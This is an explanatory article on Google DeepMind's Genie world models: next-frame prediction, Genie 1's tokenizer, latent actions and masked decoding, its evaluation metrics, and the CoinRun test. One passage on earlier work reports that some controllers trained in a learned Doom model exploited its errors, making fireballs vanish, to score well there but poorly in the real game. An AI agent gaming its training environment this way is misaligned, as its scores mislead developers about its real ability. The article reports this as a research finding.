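# Google DeepMind's Genie world models, from Genie 1 to Genie 4

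## What a world model is, and what the Genie models generate

Genie is a series of AI models from Google DeepMind that generate environments a person can move through. The user supplies a picture or a written description and then presses keys, and the model generates what the user would see next, one image at a time, without a game engine. Google DeepMind announced the first Genie in February 2024 and the fourth in October 2026. Over that time, the output went from small two-dimensional platform games at about one image a second to photorealistic scenes with sound that respond in real time. The company describes all four as world models.

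### Predicting the next frame

A world model is a model that predicts what an environment will look like next, given what has happened and what action someone takes. In symbols, it is a conditional probability distribution:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}, a_{1:t})$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, where a frame is one still image in the stream, and $a_{1:t}$ is the sequence of actions so far, ending with the button the player is pressing now. The prediction is a distribution over possible next frames because the earlier frames and actions rarely determine the next frame completely. For example, a monster across the room may or may not fire.

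Suppose a character in a platform game is running towards a ledge. The last few frames show it moving right, and the latest one shows it at the edge. If the player presses "jump", a good model might put 95% of its probability (an invented figure) on frames in which the character is slightly higher and further right, and most of the rest on frames in which the jump came too late. If the player presses nothing, the model should predict from the same frames that the character starts to fall. The model needs the earlier frames because a single still image would not show whether the character was running or standing, which affects how far it jumps.

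The model draws one frame from the distribution, adds it to the past, and takes the next button press. The probability of a whole session, given its opening frame and the player's actions, is then a product of these single steps:

$$p(x_{2:T} \mid x_1, a_{1:T-1}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}, a_{1:t})$$

In practice, a world model can draw on only a limited stretch of what it has already shown, called its memory window. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports a window of 16 frames for Genie 1, which is 1.6 seconds of the model's training video. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) reports a window of about a minute for Genie 3.

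### Video generators, game engines and Genie

A video generator, such as Google's Veo, turns a prompt into a clip. A viewer can replay the clip but can't change what happens in it. According to Bruce and colleagues, the user of a world model controls each frame, while the user of a video model controls the video only as a whole.

A game engine, the software that runs an ordinary video game, also responds at every frame, but it works from a stored description of the world, such as the coordinates of each object, the rules for collisions, and the contents of the player's inventory. When the player presses "jump", the engine changes the character's vertical speed, calculates the new position, and then draws an image from the updated numbers. The stored description would remain even if the image were deleted.

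A Genie model generates the image directly, without hand-written rules for actions such as jumping. Parker-Holder and Fruchter contrast Genie 3 with NeRFs and Gaussian splatting, which make a scene navigable using an explicit 3D representation. Genie 3 doesn't need one, and creates each frame from the world description and the user's actions. This account may be incomplete for Genie 4, because Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, credits other models from the company's Gemini family with helping to keep a simulation coherent. The page does not explain what, if anything, those models store.

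A locked door shows why stored state matters. Suppose a player finds a door locked, leaves to look for a key and returns two minutes later. A game engine stores the lock as a variable, such as "locked = true", which keeps its value while the player is away. A model that works only from past frames has no such variable. A locked door usually looks exactly like an unlocked one, so the only evidence of the lock is the few frames in which the handle did not turn. Once those frames drop out of the memory window, the model's input no longer shows that the door is locked, and the model will generate whatever doors usually do in its training videos, which is probably open. The door might also come back in a different colour. A key in the player's pocket is even harder to track, because it never appears on screen. A longer memory window only delays these problems.

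Published models fail in roughly this way. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, had people play inside several world models of the video game Minecraft. In one, Oasis, a player placed a few blocks and soon found large structures they had never built. Hafner and colleagues' own model, Dreamer 4, did much better, with 14 of 16 test tasks completed against 5 for the larger version of Oasis, but items in its inventory screen were sometimes unclear or changed over time. Google DeepMind lists drift in visual details and in object permanence among Genie 4's limitations. Object permanence means that an object stays the same, and in the same place, while it is out of view. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, report that image and video generators in general still handle persistent state and long-range consistency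 badly, however realistic their pictures.

### How a model produces a frame

A colour image at Genie 3's resolution of 720p contains about 2.8 million numbers, which would be hard to predict one by one, so models compress the video first. One way is to turn it into tokens, which are codes from a fixed set, each standing for a patch of video. Genie 1 has 1,024 such codes. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, can then predict the next video token much as it would predict the next word of a sentence, and a decoder turns the predicted tokens back into pixels.

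An autoregressive model generates each frame from the frames and actions before it, then uses that frame as input for later ones. Interactive models generally have to work this way because they cannot generate a frame that depends on the player's next action until the player has taken it.

A diffusion model turns noise into an image or video over a series of denoising steps. In training, the developers mix a clean image $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$, and the network learns to remove the noise. In the version that Hafner and colleagues describe, the mixture is $x_\tau = (1-\tau)x_0 + \tau x_1$, where $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean image), and the network predicts $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the noise to the clean image. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes small steps in the predicted direction. Typical diffusion models need 64 or more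 steps, which is slow if a player is waiting for every frame. Dreamer 4 uses four, and a later section explains how.

A model can use both diffusion and autoregression, as Genie 2 does. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an autoregressive latent diffusion model. "Latent" means that it works on compressed frames instead of pixels.

Small errors build up when a model's output is fed back in as input. A slightly smeared door frame in one image becomes part of the input for the next, and because the model learned from real video, where smeared door frames are rare, it has had little training in predicting what follows one. Even a tiny consistent bias becomes serious at these frame rates. If a model brightened every frame by a tenth of a percent, too little for anyone to notice, and nothing corrected it, then at 24 frames a second a wall would be more than four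 times as bright after one minute.

This is why Parker-Holder and Fruchter call generating an environment frame by frame a harder problem than generating an entire video. A video generator can denoise all the frames of a clip together, so that the beginning and end constrain each other. An interactive model has already shown the earlier frames to the player and cannot fix them. Developers can reduce the build-up. For example, Hafner and colleagues add a little noise to the past frames that Dreamer 4 receives, which makes the model less sensitive to its own small imperfections.

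### The work that preceded Genie

Accounts of this line of research usually start with *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). *From Masks to Worlds* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2025) credits Ha and Schmidhuber with first proposing the idea, but they presented their work as a distillation of papers from 1990 to 2015.

Their system had three parts. One network compressed each frame into a short list of numbers, $z_t$. A second network predicted the next list from the current one, the action $a_t$ and a running memory $h_t$. This prediction, $P(z_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$, is the definition above with the past summarized in $h_t$. The third part, a very small controller, chose the actions. To get training data, Ha and Schmidhuber let an agent act at random through 10,000 runs of a game and recorded every action and the resulting images.

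For a scenario in the shooting game Doom, in which the player dodges fireballs, the researchers trained the controller entirely inside the learned model, which they called a dream, and then moved it to the real game. It survived there for about 1,100 time steps on average, and 750 counted as solving the task, so training inside a generated world can work. But the dream did not keep the number of monsters right, and some controllers learned to exploit its errors, for instance by moving in a way that made fireballs vanish as they formed. The results depended heavily on how much randomness the researchers put into the dream. With very little randomness, a controller scored 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 in the dream but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than acting at random. With more, the scores were 918 in the dream and 1,092 in the real game. An agent's success in a generated world is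 therefore weak evidence of its ability until someone tests it outside that world.

*Dream to Control* (2019) introduced Dreamer, an agent that also learns its behaviour inside a learned model. Its imagined sequences start from situations in the agent's past experience, and the model predicts each new state from the previous state and action. *GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to driving on real roads. The model, built at the British self-driving company Wayve, reduces each frame of driving video to 576 tokens. It predicts the next tokens from past images, text and two action values (the car's speed and the curvature of its path). A diffusion model then turns the tokens into detailed video. Wayve trained the system on 4,700 hours of driving in London.

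All of these systems learned from action labels, which record what the player, agent or driver did at each moment. Ha and Schmidhuber had these labels because they ran the game themselves, and Wayve could record them because it collected the driving data. Internet videos almost never come with action labels, and Bruce and colleagues note that adding them afterwards is expensive. A standard Minecraft dataset, made by recording contractors' mouse and keyboard input as they played, holds 2,541 hours. By comparison, the pool of public gaming video from which Bruce and colleagues selected Genie 1's training data held more than 200,000 hours.

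Genie 1 got round the problem by inferring latent actions, which are controls that a model works out from the changes between frames without any record of the buttons pressed. The next section explains how. Later work suggests that a model needs fewer action labels than had seemed necessary, though it still needs some to tie its predictions to a particular keyboard. When Hafner and colleagues gave Dreamer 4 all 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but the actions for only 100 of them, the model recovered 85% of the benefit of full labelling on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another.

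### Why DeepMind wanted generated worlds

Google DeepMind's stated reason for building Genie is to train agents. An agent that learns by trial and error needs an environment to practise in, and one that has practised in a single game tends to be good only at that game. *Project Genie*, the post that opened Genie 3 to subscribers, notes that the company had built agents for specific settings such as chess and Go, but that general intelligence would require systems that cope with the diversity of the real world. People have to design conventional game worlds one at a time. Bruce and colleagues call the lack of rich and varied environments one of the key limitations of reinforcement learning (learning from trial, error and reward), and Parker-Holder and colleagues describe it as a bottleneck for general agents. A model that generates a new world from a sentence or a picture would remove that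 bottleneck. The same model can also replay one starting frame with different actions, so that an agent can find out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

Generating varied worlds is easier than making them accurate enough to train agents. Hafner and his co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, wrote in September 2025 that controllable video models such as Genie 3 still struggled with the precise physics of object interactions, and that this limited their use for training successful agents.

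### The four releases

- **February 2024, Genie 1.** Bruce and colleagues described a model with 11 billion parameters that turns an image into a playable 2D world, at about one frame a second. They did not release the trained model.
- **4 December 2024, Genie 2.** Parker-Holder and colleagues presented 3D worlds generated from a single image, with keyboard and mouse controls. The worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute, though most of the examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds.
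- **5 August 2025, Genie 3.** Parker-Holder and Fruchter announced worlds generated from text in real time, at 24 frames a second, that stayed consistent for a few minutes. A small group of academics and creators received access at first.
- **27 October 2026, Genie 4.** Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, announced real-time worlds with sound, more natural human motion and steering by Gemini models. Google DeepMind gives a session length, meaning how long a user may stay in one world, of around a minute, and offers the model to eligible subscribers and to software developers.

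## How Genie 1 learned controls from unlabelled video

Genie 1 is the only model in the series with a full technical paper, so much more is public about how it works than about how its successors do. Bruce and colleagues built it from three parts: a video tokenizer, which compresses frames into tokens; a latent action model, which infers what the player did between frames; and a dynamics model, which predicts the tokens of the next frame.

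| Part | Parameters | Size of its codebook | What it does during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video tokenizer | 200 million | 1,024 codes | Encodes the prompt image and decodes each new frame |
| Latent action model | 300 million | 8 codes | Nothing, apart from its table of 8 codes |
| Dynamics model | 10.1 billion | None | Generates the tokens of each new frame |

### The training videos

Bruce and colleagues searched publicly available internet videos for titles with keywords relating to 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps between ledges. The title or description also had to contain a word such as "speedrun" or "playthrough", and the search excluded titles with words such as "movie" or "unboxing". They cut the results into 55 million 16-second clips, about 244,000 hours in total, at 160 by 90 pixels and 10 frames a second.

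Many of the clips were poor, and some showed menus or the streamer's face. Team members rated 10,000 videos from 1 to 5, which took about ten hours. They discarded the middle ratings, trained a small classifier to tell the fives from the ones, and ran it on the whole collection. The classifier kept 6.8 million clips, about an eighth of the total, which came to about 30,000 hours of video from hundreds of games. A test model with 580 million parameters generated more realistic video when trained on these clips than when trained on the full collection.

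Nothing in the dataset records which buttons the players pressed.

### Turning frames into tokens

A frame of this size has 14,400 pixels with three colour values each, or 43,200 numbers. The tokenizer, a VQ-VAE, reduces these to 920 tokens. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced this type of network to compress images, sound and video into tokens.

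An encoder network first turns each patch of the image into a short list of numbers, $z_e(x)$. The system also keeps a codebook, which is a table of lists $e_1, \dots, e_K$ of the same length. It replaces the encoder's list with the nearest entry in the table:

$$z_q(x) = e_k, \quad \text{where } k = \arg\min_j \lVert z_e(x) - e_j \rVert_2$$

The token is the row number $k$. A decoder network looks up row $k$ and rebuilds the patch from it. Genie 1's lists have 32 numbers, but suppose they had only two, the encoder produced (0.9, 0.2), and the codebook held (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The nearest entry is (1, 0), so the decoder receives (1, 0), and the small difference between the two is lost.

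Training such a system has a snag. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in one number would change the error, but a small change in the encoder's output usually leaves the nearest code the same and so has no effect at all. Van den Oord and colleagues got round this by copying the gradient from the decoder's input straight back to the encoder's output, as if the lookup had not happened. The full quantity to minimize is

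$$L = -\log p(x \mid z_q(x)) + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z_e(x)] - e_k \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert z_e(x) - \mathrm{sg}[e_k] \rVert_2^2$$

where sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the quantity in brackets as a constant. The opening term penalizes a bad reconstruction. The middle term moves the chosen codebook entry towards the encoder's output, and the last one keeps the encoder's output close to the entry it has chosen. Van den Oord and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25 and found that anything from 0.1 to 2.0 worked about equally well.

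Genie 1 divides each frame into patches 4 pixels square. A frame of 160 × 90 pixels has 40 columns and 22.5 rows of patches, rounded up to 23, which makes 920 patches. Each patch becomes one of 1,024 codes, which takes 10 bits, so the frame shrinks from 345,600 bits to 9,200, about 38 times smaller.

Many earlier video tokenizers compressed each frame separately. Genie 1's encoder also uses earlier frames, so a token can carry information about motion as well as appearance. The decoder is larger than the encoder because Bruce and colleagues found that extra capacity helped more there. For the clips on their website, they trained an even larger decoder that turns the same tokens into 360p video.

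### Attention across space and time

Every part of Genie 1 is a transformer. Transformers have attention layers, which let each token draw information from other tokens. The amount of computation in a layer depends on how many pairs of tokens it compares. Sixteen frames of 920 tokens each make 14,720 tokens. If every token attended to every other, one layer would compare about 217 million pairs.

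Bruce and colleagues used a cheaper arrangement, the spatiotemporal transformer, which alternates between two kinds of attention layer. In a spatial layer, a token attends only to the tokens of its own frame. In a temporal layer, it attends only to the tokens at the same position in its own and earlier frames. With $T$ frames of $N$ tokens, the number of pairs changes roughly as follows:

$$(TN)^2 \;\longrightarrow\; TN^2 + NT^2$$

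For 16 frames, the spatial part is 16 × 920², or 13.5 million pairs, and the temporal part is at most 920 × 16², or 0.24 million. The total is about one-sixteenth of the number of pairs in full attention. Doubling the number of frames quadruples the pairs in full attention. It also quadruples the temporal part, but that part is so small that the total of the two parts only roughly doubles. This is why Bruce and colleagues describe the dominant part of the computation as growing linearly with the number of frames. By this count of pairs, the temporal part would equal the spatial part only when the window reached 920 frames, or 92 seconds of video.

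The drawback is that information travels less directly. When a character moves from the lower left of one frame to the centre of the next, no single layer connects those two patches. A temporal layer can bring information about the lower left forward into the new frame, and a spatial layer can then carry it to the centre. Stacking many layers makes such routes available, and the dynamics model has 48.

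Long windows still take a lot of computation. A one-minute window at 10 frames a second would hold 600 frames and need about 839 million pairs, roughly 61 times as many as Genie 1's 16-frame window. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of frames, which rises 37.5-fold, because the temporal part is no longer small at that length.

### Inferring actions from the change between frames

The latent action model is also a VQ-VAE, but its codebook has 8 entries and describes the change from one frame to the next. During training, its encoder receives all the frames so far together with the next one. It outputs a list of 32 numbers for the change, and the system swaps this for the nearest of the 8 entries. A decoder then predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the codes:

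$$\tilde{a}_t = \mathrm{enc}(x_{1:t},\, x_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = \mathrm{dec}(x_{1:t},\, \tilde{a}_{1:t})$$

Training reduces the difference between the predicted frame $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ and the real one. *From Video to Control* (2026), a survey of robot learning from video, calls the encoder in such a pair an inverse dynamics model, which infers the cause of a change, and the decoder a forward model, which predicts the effect.

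The encoder's input includes the frame that the decoder has to predict. If the encoder could send unlimited information, it could pass the decoder the whole frame. The prediction would be perfect, but the encoder's output would be a compressed picture, which a player couldn't use as a control. A choice among 8 codes carries only 3 bits, so the decoder has to work out nearly everything about the next frame from the earlier ones. The code can supply only a little of what those frames don't determine.

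Training uses those bits for whatever reduces the prediction error most. Suppose a character moves 4 pixels left, stays still or moves 4 pixels right, each a third of the time, while the flame of a torch on the wall jumps 1 pixel up or down at random. With no code, the best prediction puts both in the middle of their possible positions, and the average squared error is 10.7 for the character plus 1 for the flame. If the model has two codes and uses them for the flame, the total falls from 11.7 to 10.7. If it uses them for the character, one for "right" and one for "left or still", the total falls to 3.7. A third code lets the model separate "left" from "still", leaving only the flame's error of 1. Because training reduces the error, the codes come to stand for the character's movement.

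In a platform game, the player's choice often causes the biggest unpredictable change on the screen. The view usually scrolls with the character, so a step to the right moves almost every pixel. Gravity needs no code, because the decoder can learn to predict from the earlier frames that a character in mid-air will fall. All the clips share the same 8 codes, so a code for "move right", which reduces the error in nearly all of them, is more useful than one for "a red flag appears on this castle", which would reduce it in only a handful.

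The encoder works on pixels, although the dynamics model works on tokens. Bruce and colleagues tried feeding the encoder tokens instead, but this gave players less control. They suspect that tokenizing loses some information about movement.

Researchers had inferred latent actions from recordings before Genie 1. *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018) described an agent that did this and then used a few interactions with the environment to match the latent actions to real ones. Its first author, Ashley Edwards, later co-led the Genie project. In *Playable Video Generation*, Menapace, Lathuilière and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder and decoder on unlabelled video with a discrete action as the bottleneck, so that a user could pick an action at every step. Schmidt and Jiang (2023) used latent actions to train agents in *Learning to Act without Actions*. According to Bruce and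 colleagues, Menapace's system covered specific domains and could not create a new environment from a prompt, and earlier work on latent actions for agents had not reached a scale comparable to Genie's.

### What the bottleneck does not guarantee

*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) defines the goal of this kind of training as learning latent actions that are highly informative about the true actions. But the training measures only how well the decoder reconstructs the next frame, so it doesn't distinguish changes the player caused from other changes of the same size.

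Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, worked out when the two goals coincide. They replaced the neural networks with linear functions, which makes the problem solvable on paper, and wrote the next observation as

$$o' = o + q + \epsilon$$

where $q$ is the change caused by the player's action and $\epsilon$ is everything else. Provided that $q$ and $\epsilon$ are unrelated to the current observation, training then amounts to principal component analysis of $q + \epsilon$, a standard technique that finds the directions in which data vary most. If $\epsilon$ is zero and the latent has at least as many dimensions as the true action, it captures all the information in the action without ever having received a label. This is the best theoretical support for Genie 1's approach.

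Random noise spread evenly over the image does little harm in this model, but other moving things do more. In simulations where other agents' effects were half as strong as the player's, the latent captured the player's action first. When their effects were twice as strong, it captured the other agents first, and no latent size kept them out. Labelling 1% of the data with true actions fixed this. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin et al., 2025) likewise argues that latent actions tend to match the true ones when nothing else in the scene is moving, and that otherwise training needs some labels.

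Genie 1 had no labels, so it depended on suitable videos. Platform games are a good case because one character dominates the screen. The filtering probably helped too, because a streamer's face in the corner moves for reasons unrelated to the game. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing clips with strong disturbances of this kind.

Skilled players can make controls harder to learn because their actions are predictable. If every player jumps at the edge of a pit, the decoder can predict the jump from the picture without a code for it. Zhang and colleagues found that the more predictably the recorded player acts, the less information the latent contains about the action, and they suggest that recordings of experts may not be enough. Bruce and colleagues had searched for speedruns, which are expert recordings, but they also had playthroughs from hundreds of games, and differences between players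 may have supplied enough variety.

The linear analysis also shows that the same code can mean different things in different scenes. The latent can mix information about the change with information about the current picture, because the decoder can subtract the picture. In principle, code 3 could mean "right" in a forest and "left" in a cave. Bruce and colleagues found that in practice Genie 1's codes kept their meaning from scene to scene. Zhang and colleagues studied continuous latents and left codebooks like Genie 1's to future work, so their results indicate what can go wrong with Genie 1 but not how often it did.

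Eight codes is a compromise. Bruce and colleagues saw some benefit from larger codebooks, but a larger set of actions is harder for people and AI agents to use. Systems that no human has to steer can use far more codes. *ELA* (2026), a robot-learning method, represents a latent action with 16 codes. On two manipulation tasks, its success rate was 83% with a codebook of 6,561 entries but 47% with 625. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), Garrido and colleagues found that the usual codebooks could not capture the complexity of actions in varied real-world video, while continuous latents with limited information could.

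### Predicting a frame by filling in masked tokens

The dynamics model holds about 94% of Genie 1's parameters and generates everything the player sees after the prompt. It takes the tokens of earlier frames and the latent action for each step, and predicts the tokens of the next frame.

A language model would produce those 920 tokens one at a time, running the network once for each. *MaskGIT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that generating a single image of 1,024 tokens this way takes about 30 seconds on a graphics processor. Its alternative starts with every token masked, or replaced by a placeholder. In each pass, the network assigns a probability to every possible code at each masked position and draws a token for each position. The system keeps the tokens to which the network gave the highest probability, masks the rest again and runs another pass, in which the kept tokens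 help the network predict the others.

Several passes are better than one because a single pass chooses each token independently of the others. Suppose an enemy is equally likely to step left or right. A single pass might put its head on the left and its feet on the right. With several passes, the network can place the head first, then use its position to place the feet underneath.

Genie 1 uses 25 passes for each frame, whereas Chang and colleagues needed 8 for an image of 256 tokens. Bruce and colleagues do not say how many tokens each pass keeps, but Chang and colleagues got their best results by keeping few at first and more later, following a cosine curve. On that schedule, Genie 1 would have kept about 45 of a frame's 920 tokens after the fifth pass and about 250 after the twelfth, leaving about 670 for the last 13.

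During training, Bruce and colleagues hid a random share of the video tokens, between half and all of them, and trained the network to assign high probability to the correct tokens. The high share matters because generation starts from a completely masked frame. BERT, the language model that popularized this kind of training, masks only 15% of its tokens, a share that Chang and colleagues consider unsuitable for generating images from scratch.

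The model adds the numbers that represent the chosen latent action to the numbers that represent the video tokens. Bruce and colleagues found that this gave better control than the more common method of attaching the action to the frame as a separate item. However, *Jasmine* (2025), an open reimplementation, had to place the actions in front of the video tokens to reproduce a simple game faithfully.

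### Training and the token count

Bruce and colleagues trained the tokenizer first and then kept it fixed. They trained the latent action model and the dynamics model together, but blocked gradients from the dynamics model to the latent actions, so the latent action model learned those actions only by reconstructing frames. The dynamics model could have served as the latent action model's decoder, but the researchers found that a separate, lighter decoder worked better.

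The final run had 125,000 steps. Each step used 512 sequences of 16 frames, so the total number of tokens was

$$920 \times 16 \times 512 \times 125{,}000 \approx 942 \text{ billion}$$

This matches the total that Bruce and colleagues report and confirms that each frame has 920 tokens, a number they do not state. With 22 rows of patches instead of 23, the total would have been 901 billion.

Genie 1's training run was equivalent to slightly less than one full pass through its dataset. The run covered 64 million sequences, or 1.02 billion frames, and the filtered dataset holds 6.8 million clips of 160 frames each, or 1.09 billion frames. Training used 256 of Google's TPU v5p chips and about 6.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations.

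### One turn of play

During play, the latent action model's encoder cannot infer an action from the next frame, because the system has not generated it yet. The player chooses the action instead. The model's decoder served only to provide a training signal. Of the model's 300 million parameters, play requires only the codebook, which is 8 lists of 32 numbers.

A turn then runs as follows:

1. The player supplies an opening image, which can be a photograph, a sketch or the output of an image generator. The tokenizer's encoder turns it into 920 tokens.
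2. The player picks a whole number from 0 to 7, and the system looks up that row of the codebook.
3. The dynamics model takes the tokens and the looked-up numbers, starts with a fully masked new frame, and fills it in over 25 passes. Bruce and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the draws are, to 2.
4. The tokenizer's decoder turns the new tokens into pixels, and the player sees the next frame.
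5. The new tokens join the history, and the player picks another number.

Training produces 8 numbered codes without names, so the player has to try them out to learn what each one does. Bruce and colleagues compare this to learning the buttons on a new controller. In their examples, different codes moved the character left, moved it right, made it jump or did nothing. Genie 2 replaced the numbered codes with ordinary keyboard and mouse controls.

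Researchers can also take the codes from a real clip. The latent action model's encoder infers a code for each change between frames, and the dynamics model regenerates the clip from its first frame and those codes. A 16-frame clip has 15 changes, so at three bits each the codes take up 45 bits. Changing the codes produces a different continuation from the same first frame.

Genie 1 ran at about one frame a second. The most likely reason is that each frame took 25 passes through a network of 10.1 billion parameters, though Bruce and colleagues do not explain the speed or say what hardware they used for play. Each pass depends on the tokens already in place, so it cannot start until the previous one has finished. Each parameter requires roughly two arithmetic operations per token, so a frame takes at least 460 trillion operations, even if the system reuses all its calculations for earlier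 frames. To match the 10 frames a second of its training videos, Genie 1 would have needed 250 passes every second.

Genie 1's memory holds only 16 frames. These cover 1.6 seconds of movement in the game, but the model runs so slowly that a player waits about 16 seconds to see them. After that, the opening image drops out of memory, and the model continues entirely from frames it has generated.

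## What experiments with Genie 1 showed

Bruce and colleagues measured how realistic Genie 1's video looks and how much the player's actions change it. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, for example by generating realistic gameplay footage that ignores the player's actions and so can't be played.

### Measuring realism and control

For realism, they used the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares a set of generated clips with a set of real ones. A separate video-recognition network turns each clip into a list of numbers that describe its content and motion. FVD then compares the averages $\mu$ of these numbers, and their covariances $\Sigma$ (how they vary together), in the real set $r$ and the generated set $g$:

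$$\mathrm{FVD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FVD is better. If the network produced only one number per clip, FVD would be the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Suppose the real clips have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated clips have an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. The FVD is then 1 + 1 = 2. The standard deviation term penalizes a model whose clips are too much alike. FVD depends heavily on the dataset, so a score on robot video is of little use for judging a score on platform games.

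For control, Bruce and colleagues devised their own measure. They take a real clip, infer its latent actions, and regenerate the clip with those actions. Then they regenerate it with random actions and check how much worse the match to the real clip becomes:

$$\Delta\mathrm{PSNR} = \mathrm{PSNR}(x, \hat{x}) - \mathrm{PSNR}(x, \hat{x}')$$

Here $x$ is the real frame, $\hat{x}$ is the frame generated with the inferred actions, and $\hat{x}'$ is the frame generated with random ones. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures in decibels how closely two images match. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is $10 \log_{10}(1/\mathrm{MSE})$, where MSE is the mean squared difference between their pixels. Bruce and colleagues always report the result for the fourth time step.

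Suppose a character runs right for four steps. With the inferred actions, the model also moves it right, and the mean squared error is 0.0020, which gives a PSNR of 27.0. With random actions, the character ends up somewhere else, the error is 0.0031, and the PSNR is 25.1. The difference, ΔPSNR, is 1.9. A model that ignored its actions would score about zero. A high score shows that the actions affect the picture, but not that they correspond to the buttons on a controller.

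### Scaling and design choices

To test whether larger models work better, Bruce and colleagues trained seven dynamics models with between 41 million and 2.7 billion parameters, using the same tokenizer and latent action model for all of them. Each model trained for 200,000 steps with 256 sequences per step, or about 750 billion tokens in total. The smallest took three days on 64 of Google's TPU v2 chips, and the largest took 16 days on 256 of the newer TPU v3 chips. Every increase in size lowered the final training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the hidden tokens. Memorization is unlikely to explain this, because each run covered about 819 million frames, fewer than the 1.09 billion in the dataset.

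The researchers also trained a model with 2.3 billion parameters on batches of 128, 256 and 448 sequences, and larger batches gave a lower loss. However, all three runs had the same number of steps, so the run with the largest batches used 3.5 times as much video as the run with the smallest. The lower loss could therefore have come from the larger batches, the additional video or both.

Based on these results, Bruce and colleagues built the final model, which used almost ten times as much computation as the largest of the seven size runs. They give no FVD or ΔPSNR for it, only examples, all of which start from images unlike the training videos, such as sketches and photographs. The characters move when the player repeats an action, and in one scene the foreground shifts more than the background, as it does in many platform games. These examples show what the model can do, but because they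 were selected, readers can't tell from them how often it fails.

The measured comparisons all come from smaller models:

| Comparison | Version | FVD (lower is better) | ΔPSNR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to latent action model, platform games | Tokens | 38.8 | 1.33 |
| | Pixels (Genie 1) | 40.1 | 1.91 |
| Input to latent action model, robot video | Tokens | 257.8 | 1.65 |
| | Pixels (Genie 1) | 136.4 | 2.07 |
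| Tokenizer | Each frame separately | 114.5 | 1.39 |
| | Full attention over space and time | 272.7 | 1.37 |
| | Alternating attention (Genie 1) | 81.4 | 1.66 |

On platform games, using pixels made the video very slightly less realistic but gave much more control. A ΔPSNR of 1.91 means random actions raised the squared error by about 55%, compared with about 36% for 1.33. On robot video, using pixels improved both realism and control.

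The tokenizer results are more surprising, because full attention should be able to do anything that alternating attention can. The full-attention tokenizer produced the worst video, even though it used 1.6 GB of memory and the alternating one used 0.9 GB. Bruce and colleagues found that it tended to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training clips that didn't carry over to new ones. The comparison used coarser patches than the final model, so these FVD scores can't be compared with those higher up the table.

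Filtering the training videos lowered FVD from 61.4 to 54.8. None of these figures has an error range, so the smallest differences, such as 38.8 against 40.1, may be noise.

### The robot-video model

Bruce and colleagues trained a separate model with 2.5 billion parameters on videos of robot arms to test whether the method works outside games. They combined about 130,000 demonstrations from an earlier Google robotics project, RT-1, with 209,000 episodes from another project and some simulated data. The recordings included the robots' true actions, but the researchers used only the video. They kept the settings that had worked best on platform games.

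The model reached an FVD of 82.7 on test videos. When the researchers repeated a latent action five times from each of three starting frames, the arm moved the same way in all three cases. They could label three of the actions "down", "up" and "left". The model also learned something about how objects respond to the arm, such as how a bag of crisps deforms.

The evidence that the actions are consistent is a small set of pictures. Bruce and colleagues could have used the discarded labels to measure how well each code matched the arm's true movements, but reported no such test. Robot-arm footage is also a favourable case, since the arm usually causes most of the motion.

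### The CoinRun imitation test

The strongest evidence that the latent actions are meaningful comes from CoinRun, a 2D platform game with automatically generated levels. Bruce and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn to play it from video of an expert AI agent, without a record of the expert's button presses.

1. The researchers took the latent action model that had learned from internet videos and froze it, so that it learned nothing more.
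2. They ran it on the expert's videos. For each pair of neighbouring frames, it produced one of the eight codes.
3. They trained a policy, a network that chooses actions, to look at recent frames and predict which code the expert's next move would have.
4. They took a small set of expert play that did come with button presses and listed which real buttons had accompanied each code.
5. During play, the policy picks a code, and the system draws a button at random from that code's list.

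If code 3 appeared 40 times in the labelled set, 36 times with "right" and 4 times with "jump right", then when the policy chose code 3, the agent would press "right" 90% of the time.

With 200 labelled samples, an average of 25 per code, the agent solved as many levels as a policy trained directly on the expert's true actions. This held for both the easy and hard versions of CoinRun, a game Genie 1 had almost certainly never seen. The researchers tested each agent on 100 levels and averaged the results over five training runs.

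Step 4 makes this a demanding test of consistency because each code's list is the same throughout the game. If code 3 had meant "right" in one level and "left" in another, the agent would often have pressed the wrong button. This largely rules out, at least in CoinRun, the worry from the previous section that a code's meaning might depend on the scene.

The test is much weaker evidence on whether agents can train inside generated worlds, which is what Google DeepMind wanted Genie for. The agent learned from recordings of the real CoinRun and then played the real game, and the test didn't use the dynamics model, which generates the worlds. The agent also copied an expert, so the test doesn't show that it could discover a good strategy by trial and error. Bruce and colleagues did show Genie 1 generating varied continuations from screenshots of unfamiliar training environments, but they didn't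 train an agent in those continuations.

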